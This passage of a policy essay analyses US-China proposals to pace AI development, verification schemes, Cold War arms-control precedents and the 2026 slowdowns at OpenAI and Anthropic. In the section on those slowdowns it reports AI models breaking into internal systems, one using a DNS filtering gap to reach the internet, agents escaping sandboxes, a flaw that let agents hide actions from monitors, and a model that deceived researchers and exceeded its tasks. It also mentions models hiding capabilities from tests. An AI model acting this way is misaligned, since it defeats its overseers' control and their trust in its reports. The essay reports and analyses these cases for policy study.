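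Chinese experts also object to the campaign against distillation. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic accepts legitimate uses of it. But his reply doesn't address the accusation, which concerns fake accounts and copying without permission.

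The Cairo Review argues more broadly that American controls have prevented an international system for AI safety, which can't work without China. It quotes Amodei's own warning from 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". But in September 2026, with most of the controls still in place, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so controls don't rule out all cooperation. However, a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any progress.

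Some parts of the package are probably much less provocative than others. China has little reason to object if American companies guard their model weights better, since it would expect its own companies to do the same. Blocking fake accounts is also fairly easy to defend. Chip controls are probably more provocative because they deny China something it could otherwise buy. An American government could relax them in return for Chinese restraint, but Amodei would keep them throughout, so he would need to offer China something else.

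## Could the United States and China slow down together?

If the United States and China slowed down together, America would not have to give up any of its lead. American officials usually dismiss the idea because they doubt that China would agree. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China about AI, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, gives two readings of this remark. Bessent may have meant that China's refusal is the real obstacle, in which case Chinese consent would remove it, or he may have meant that nothing would change his mind.

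### What an agreement would have to settle

Negotiators would first have to choose what to limit. The main options differ in how easily companies could evade them and how they would affect the American lead.

| What the agreement limits | Main weakness | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Better methods get more out of the same compute every year | Shrinks if both countries face the same ceiling |
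| Compute used for research | Inspectors have to tell research from serving customers | Lasts if both cut by the same percentage, shrinks under a common ceiling |
| Use of AI to automate research | From outside, it looks like ordinary programming | Stays roughly the same |
| Dangerous capabilities | Models may hide what they can do | Disappears once China reaches the limit |

A limit on the compute used in training runs is the simplest to write down, but it goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls twentyfold in a year, as MIRI guesses, a year from now companies could stay under the limit and still build models that would take 20 times the limit to train today. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

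China has suggested something closer to a limit on capabilities. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. Such a limit would leave most AI unrestricted, but it depends on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities even when a model hides them.

Who is ahead at the end depends on where the limit is set. If both countries halved the compute their companies use for research, American laboratories would still have 16 times as much as Chinese ones, so on IFP's figures the lead would stay at about six and a half months. If negotiators instead set a common ceiling at four times what the top Chinese laboratories have today, American companies would have to give up three quarters of their research compute, while Chinese companies could keep adding compute until they drew level, eliminating the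 lead that compute provides.

Equal percentage cuts would even make America's lead last longer, because a slower China would take longer to reach today's frontier. China therefore has reason to dislike equal cuts, while America has reason to dislike a common ceiling. Bessent said in November that American laboratories' "substantial lead" was the country's best protection against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Trump made a similar point about nuclear weapons that month, remarking that it is very hard for a leader to say he has 4,000 of them and will give up half, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*.

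A compromise might let China match America's best models while America kept its much larger stock of chips to run them on. Both countries could then claim some success, but America would have to accept that its safety no longer depended on having the best model.

The two countries would also have to agree on how long the slowdown lasts. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, points out that the major arms-control agreements relied on ceilings, timetables, verification and phased cuts rather than an immediate end to all weapons research. China would probably accept second place for a year more readily than for good. But a one-year deal would encourage both sides to spend the year preparing to race again.

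### Using trade to get a deal

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare written with Simon Goldstein, that the main obstacle is rank. China will not sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, he says, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or cutting Chinese companies off, to get a mutual deal. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", can mean restricting trade to obtain pacing or giving up restrictions in return for it. Both readings fit, because the threat is useful in a negotiation only if the United States holds back once China agrees.

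The claim about second place is convincing if the deal is permanent. Chinese experts already describe American pacing proposals as an attempt to keep China behind. The claim is less convincing for a short deal, because China has been behind throughout the race and would give up only the chance to catch up while the deal lasted.

China might also gain from a deal in ways unrelated to rank. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its hold on power. The party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. A mutual slowdown would bind such a company. The Center says the two governments would not have to trust each other's intentions as long as both understood the danger.

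It is unclear how seriously China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) thought that people in Beijing who were concerned about safety were winning the argument "for now". He cited the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, who had warned about reckless development and received a letter of praise from Xi. Since then, Xi has said that AI must always stay under human control, but the government adviser Gao Wen has said that development comes first.

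If China does refuse, a threat can make refusal worse for China, though it won't make second place more attractive. Suppose America threatened to cut the top Chinese laboratories' compute to a quarter of its present level. On IFP's figures, China would then be choosing between staying six and a half months behind under a deal and eventually falling nearly ten months behind without one. Like the threat of sabotage in the payoff example, this threat would lower the value of racing, but with less risk of war.

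Three extra months may not be enough, however. A government that thinks second place will lead to American domination is unlikely to accept it just to avoid a somewhat larger gap. The threat would work better alongside an offer that addressed China's objection, such as a shared limit on the most dangerous capabilities.

The United States may also have less leverage over China than it seems. China is already turning down H200 chips, although Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's plan for its own AI supply chain long predates the American restrictions. Bargaining with chips also started poorly, since Carnegie found no sign that Trump had received anything in return when he decided in late 2025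 to sell China better ones.

Rented compute gives America more leverage, because Chinese companies use so many American chips in foreign data centres. But the Commerce Department moved to restrict those rentals on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. America can't threaten a restriction it has already imposed, though it can offer to lift it. An administration that believes America's lead in AI protects the country may not want to make that offer.

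China could also retaliate by restricting its rare earth exports. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two governments had extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. A new threat would therefore come at a delicate time.

China would have to believe that America would relax the restrictions if China complied and reimpose them if China cheated. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls in place throughout, which would leave China with little to gain by agreeing. Salib's strategy looks most promising if America is willing to lift the throttling in exchange for China's cooperation, and less so if throttling is a permanent policy that China could escape only by building its own chips.

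### Containing a rival or binding everyone

Another approach, "contain and verify", starts from the question of what America would do after winning. Even if America builds powerful AI first and keeps it under control, China can still build it later. If a Chinese system could disrupt America's nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, America would gain little from having a system that could disrupt China's more reliably. To be safe, America would have to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities, and China would have the same reason to stop America.

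On this view, the race ends only when each side can confirm that the other has stopped trying. America would need ways to check this even after a victory, so it might as well develop them now and use them to avoid the race. This is a good argument for research on verification, whichever side of the debate one takes. It is a weaker argument for expecting a deal, because China has shown no willingness to give up and America might need an overwhelming lead to persuade it.

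PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that would bind all countries. It would ban training general AI systems above a set level of power until developers could show that the systems were safe, and an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce the ban. Unlike Salib's deal, which would slow the race, the treaty would suspend it, so being second would matter less while nobody was allowed to go further.

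"Contain and verify" could begin with just the United States and China and a short list of capabilities. A treaty has to cover every country that could build advanced AI systems, and it would stop a lot of work that might turn out to be harmless. But "contain and verify" also has to expand to other countries, because a capability that America fears in Chinese hands would be just as dangerous in anyone else's.

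### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would probably begin by counting chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and each chip could carry a number that its owner had to register. Inspectors would have reason to investigate if a data centre held more chips than its owner had declared, or if a factory had shipped more than owners had registered. The count would miss chips already smuggled into China, and it would be hard to check the output of Chinese factories without China's help.

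Throttling China's chip supply to pressure it into negotiating could make an agreement harder to check. As long as China depends on American chips, American companies know roughly how many it has, but outsiders lose that information if restrictions push China to make its own.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling, and their construction is visible in satellite images. But those images can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors have to go inside to check.

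Inspectors inside a data centre could compare records of chip activity with what the company had declared. They could also interview staff, who often know about work that isn't in the records. Companies and governments would worry that foreign inspectors were stealing secrets, so an agreement might let the inspectors check only how much compute went to each kind of work, without seeing the models.

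Some work would escape these checks. Researchers can look for better methods with small experiments, or split a larger project between many ordinary data centres. A company could also use an existing model to speed up its research while appearing to serve customers. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a secret training run as large as today's biggest, but they would be unlikely to notice that a few hundred people had found a way to do the next run at a tenth of the cost.

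### How much cheating a lead can absorb

Verification doesn't have to be perfect if America can afford to lose some ground before it finds out. Suppose America is six and a half months ahead and wants to stay at least three months ahead, so it can lose three and a half. Both countries agree to stop research completely, but China secretly keeps going with a share *h* of its research compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, which roughly fits Parrack's estimates, America has

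3.5/√*h* months

before it has lost too much.

| Share of China's research compute still in use | Speed of Chinese research | Time before America loses 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% of normal | 35 months |
| 10% | 32% of normal | 11 months |
| 25% | 50% of normal | 7 months |
| 100% | Normal | 3.5 months |

With a lead of this size, America could therefore stay ahead for years despite a small secret Chinese project, but inspectors would have to find a larger one within months. They would also have to allow for the time American companies need to restart. If that took two months and China went to full speed as soon as it was caught, America would lose another two months of its lead. Inspectors would then have less than five months to find a project using a tenth of China's compute.

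China might progress more slowly than the table shows because it would have no new American models to copy. But recursive self-improvement could make its progress much faster. If a secret project with a tenth of China's compute progressed at five times the speed in the table, it would use up America's margin in a little over two months.

China would have more to fear from American cheating than America would from Chinese cheating, because China has no lead to protect it and much less compute. A tenth of American laboratories' compute is 1.6 times all the compute of the top Chinese laboratories. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspections in America than America needed in China. American companies might find these inspections harder to accept than the slowdown itself, though American discussion of verification is mostly about how to catch China.

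### Two Cold War precedents

Rivals have restrained themselves before while still competing. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and they kept building bombs and missiles. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. It tested a bomb two days later and carried out dozens more tests that autumn, including the largest explosion humans have ever caused. It had clearly prepared while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

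This suggests that two hostile countries can hold back for a useful length of time without trusting each other. It also shows that an AI pause would have to guard against a side that plans to quit, because that side can choose the moment and have everything ready. It could stockpile chips, prepare data and design its next training run without breaking a rule against training.

An AI pause would be harder to check than the moratorium. A nuclear explosion sends out shock waves, and one above ground also leaves fallout, so a country could hardly miss a big test, whereas training a model leaves no such trace. The difficulty of checking also shaped the treaty that followed in 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year on its territory,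 while the United States wanted at least seven. An AI agreement might likewise cover very large training runs but not smaller experiments, which would leave much of the research unrestricted.

A country would also gain more by cheating on an AI pause than on a pause in nuclear testing. In 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, so a few months of extra tests could not decide the Cold War. Secret AI research over the same period might matter far more if one system could help build the next.

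The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when nobody checks whether countries are complying with a treaty. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and possession of biological weapons, but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. Much of the programme was disguised as the work of a civilian drug agency. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but couldn't prove the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

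Frontier AI development is easier to detect than a biological weapons programme. A laboratory that grows anthrax can pass for a vaccine plant, but a hundred thousand chips won't fit in a small building. Research into better AI methods is harder to detect because, as in biology, a small team can do it in secret and has innocent reasons for owning the equipment. It took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, so an AI agreement should probably protect people in both countries who report violations.

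The Soviet Union gained little by cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. America had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, because it could rely on nuclear ones, so it was safe even if the Soviets cheated. It could keep to an AI agreement as safely only if it had defences that would protect it from whatever China might secretly build and that didn't depend on having the best model.

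China may draw a different lesson from Cold War arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up their coordination on nuclear weapons. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but an American who presents it as the model for an AI deal is implicitly comparing China to the losing side.

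### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China were talking about AI before anyone proposed pacing it. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to open a channel for AI talks. A year later they agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts.

Before his September 2026 summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries could compete on AI but also cooperate, and should not guard against each other.

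At the summit, the governments made two modest agreements, to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House announced the dialogue as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said only that it respected the American wording, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

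The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely incident would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Without a channel, the victim might take this for a deliberate attack.

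Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the two sides had talked by the deadline, but press coverage describes no separate session of the new dialogue.

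The main result Bessent announced was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. This covers more than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting mentions it. It also doesn't address how fast either country develops AI. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work out sensible rules together, though he has also said that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

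The Center for American Progress had proposed five outcomes for the September talks, which are useful to compare with what the governments had announced by late November.

| Proposed result | Announced by late November |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed, with the details still open |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for pacing | None |
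| A working group on pacing, with a date to meet | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no mention of pacing |
| A joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI | None |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | General remarks about human control, and none on pacing |

The shared research would be the easiest of these to agree on because, unlike with a slowdown, neither side would have to check that the other was complying. The Center argues that America might gain by publishing its methods for controlling AI even if China published nothing, since safer Chinese models would be safer for Americans too.

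Experts don't expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes China as unwilling to make or keep strong commitments on AI safety. Chris McGuire of the Council thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He says America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

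The incident channel could still help make a later slowdown possible. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on, and probably hire technical staff to assess them. Verifying a slowdown would require much the same reporting rules and staff. So far, neither government has offered to let the other check anything.

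## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

While the two governments talked, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work, though no treaty or law required it. These slowdowns offer only limited evidence of how much restraint hurts a company in a race, because each company chose what to stop and neither stopped everything.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason |
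|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller runs and work on other models | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Product launches | A model in training had reached the internet |
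| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Its release, planned for October | Work on a newer version | It did not keep reliably to its instructions |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training and new product features | Other training | Claude's unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic, November to January at least | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days | Safety and security work with the model | Time to study the model first |
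| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Poor detection of misuse |

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had broken into its own research systems. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The halt was over by the time the company announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to isolate risky work from the internet, attack its own defences and monitor more of what its models did. It now expects staff to stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

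Some of the costs continue after the pause ends. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but gives no figure in dollars or months.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president calling the model a "generational leap". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the delayed run was for future versions of Astra, so any time lost to the hold would show up in those versions rather than in the September release.

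OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions. On 7 August the company added stricter rules for Astra alone. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These figures imply that the other models were already using nearly three times as much compute as Astra, since

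0.85 × 59.2% ÷ 17.2% ≈ 2.9.

Total compute in the work OpenAI analysed therefore fell by only about 2%. Researchers had moved to other models rather than stopping.

The July shutdown covered much more of the company's research and reduced its total compute use, while the August rules mostly shifted compute to other work. Narrow restrictions may therefore disrupt a company little, but they also slow its overall research less than they appear to. They could still improve safety if the other models are much less dangerous than the restricted one.

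### The September pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training reached the internet. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

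OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards and said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

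OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents that moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and cut off internet access during training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the pause had some benefits outside OpenAI.

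OpenAI itself decided that its repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

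OpenAI's customers may barely have noticed the pause, because during it the company launched two finished models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A short halt in training can leave sales unaffected for months.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra affected sales more directly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release 6.1 in October, so its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

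### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's summer slowdown followed incidents in which Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. It also gave security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work. Irving similarly proposes that a company use a pause to reassign its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the reassignments began in April, and that Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

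Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

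Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and the gap to China is generally six to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of such a lead over China. But he also admits, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that smaller-scale work will win back part of the lost time. Lifland estimates that a delay of this kind postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei is measuring the delay against the gaps between competitors, while Lifland is measuring its effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. A later start could set Anthropic back weeks in its competition with OpenAI while research continues to bring more powerful AI closer at almost the same speed.

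*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when pretraining starts. It concedes that the schedule probably did slip, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

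The 14-day wait is just as hard to check, because Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. It is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

The release hold lasts until Anthropic's classifiers get better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new models to sell when the hold began.

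Anthropic gave up more in a delay earlier in the year, when it kept Mythos from general release between February and June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, still topped every major benchmark when it came out on 9 June, according to The Next Web. This is probably the clearest example from 2026 of a company giving up part of its lead and staying ahead, though its advantage was brief.

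### What happened to rankings, share prices and the Chinese gap

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index. Freedom Bunker is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, so its count deserves some caution, as does Google's claim about its own model. But there is no sign that Google slowed down because its rivals had.

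The rankings show no clear penalty for pausing. Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released just after its pause, initially scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis revised its index four days later, and Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on the new version. In November OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

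Investors don't seem to have punished the companies either. Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each. They had fallen as low as $73.85 by 25 November, but on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose more than 11% to above $102 by early afternoon. According to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding them at the close. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the rise came from the announcement. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after two pauses and a cancelled model. It had also postponed its stock-market listing until the next year, but Bloomberg doesn't give the reasons.

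Effects on revenue are harder to find. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, and Amodei says the company has given up revenue in the past. Neither statement isolates the effect of the 2026 delays, and both companies were also changing prices and products then.

The gap between US and Chinese models did not visibly shrink. Estimates late in the year put it at six or seven months, about the same as the average since 2023. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and estimates of the gap at any one time differ by about three months, so a loss of 25 days would not show up in them.

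The events of 2026 show that a frontier company can stop some important training for a week or two without immediately losing its customers, its investors or its place near the top. They can't show how damaging a six-month pause would be, or whether China would slow down if it had fewer new American models to copy. Most models released in the autumn depended on research from before the pauses, and the effects of Anthropic's pretraining delay can't appear until the next model is ready in 2027.

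### Why companies find it hard to slow down alone

Anthropic's original safety policy, as PC Gamer recounts, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran its safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it and promised instead to put safeguards in place and publish its risk assessments. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that only "statements of intent" were left.

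In June Anthropic said it would pause if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that this condition is demanding, since a single rival could prevent the pause by refusing. The November delay has no such condition, so Anthropic did eventually slow some of its work alone, though the measure it chose was small, temporary and easy to reverse. If the June offer was sincere, Anthropic would rather pause with its competitors than keep going while they pause, which means it sees the race as a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

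Amodei thinks one company can change what the others do. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also says that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. This strategy therefore gives a company more reason to adopt good practices than to slow down, since a company that slowed enough to fall behind would lose some of its influence.

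Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to solve the problem together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and violations can lead to prison sentences and triple damages. Companies can usually lobby together for a new law, and agreeing on safety tests carries fairly little risk. Agreeing to delay products or limit research is much riskier, because it may look like a cartel restricting supply. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

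A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that nobody could justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. They might have a better case, since they would be limiting research rather than fixing prices, but they would face serious penalties if they lost.

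Each company can still slow down on its own and hope that others follow. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. A public offer to slow down only if named rivals do the same is legally riskier, because regulators might treat it as an invitation to collude. This helps explain why Amodei wants an antitrust exemption.

### Whether pacing serves the companies in front

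A company that is ahead has a reason to want everyone to slow down. Dave Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that he wasn't worried enough about AI to put off going public. According to Freedom Bunker, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam similarly complains that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

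Karpf is also sceptical of the evaluators who are supposed to check that companies keep their word. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic employees might start hoping for a job there, and if Anthropic's funders paid them equally well, they would be less independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Mowshowitz writes that by November, companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them as much access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

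Supporters of pacing can reply that it also burdens the leading companies, which would have little reason to restrict themselves if they wanted only to hold back rivals. Amodei's proposed laws would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small startup would be exempt. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding Mythos back, and OpenAI uses extra compute for monitoring and lost several weeks of sales of an improved Astra.

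This is a good reply to the claim that pacing is purely a commercial trick. It answers Le Pogam less well, because a challenger would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The November delay is weak evidence of sincerity, since outsiders can't check it and Anthropic had already released the products that would earn it money that quarter. The Mythos delay is better evidence because Anthropic held back a finished model that it could have sold. A policy can benefit the company that proposes it and still make AI safer, so Karpf's objections are strongest against letting Anthropic design and police the rules, and weaker against slowing down.

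### Whether accidents make pacing free

Parrack suggests that accidents might slow a sprinting company as much as pacing would, and OpenAI's record allows a rough test. Between 20 July and 1 October, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for 25 of the 73 days. If all its other work had stopped on those days too, it would have averaged about 66% of full speed and made less progress than a company that worked steadily at 70% without accidents.

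But that was an unusually bad period. If those 25 days were the only interruptions in a year, the average would be 93% of full speed. Much of OpenAI's other research also continued, so the true loss was smaller. On these figures, accidents could offset a mild slowdown, but a company at half speed would still fall far behind.

Pacing would also have to prevent the accidents. OpenAI tested its defences by attacking them during the summer pause, yet a model got past them 23 days after the largest run restarted. A slower company could have left the same gap in its filtering, though it might have found the gap first if it had used the extra time to look. The GPT-6.1 cancellation fits Parrack's argument somewhat better, because more work on the model's behaviour before the planned release might have made scrapping it unnecessary.

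## How did the race with China become an argument against restraint?

American companies and politicians cited China as a reason to leave technology companies alone years before anyone proposed pausing AI. They have since used the same argument for very different policies, including strict limits on chip exports, a bigger military budget and a ban on state AI laws. Fear of China seems to have changed what the government did in some cases, but in others it mostly helped people defend policies they already wanted.

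### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition. The planners also admitted that China lacked "high-end chips", a weakness the United States exploited five years later.

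American defence circles reacted quickly. The consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, sponsored an article in The Atlantic about a technological contest at least as important as the space race. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes this reaction and much of what followed in her Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. Zuckerberg warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies. He said America would fall behind if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

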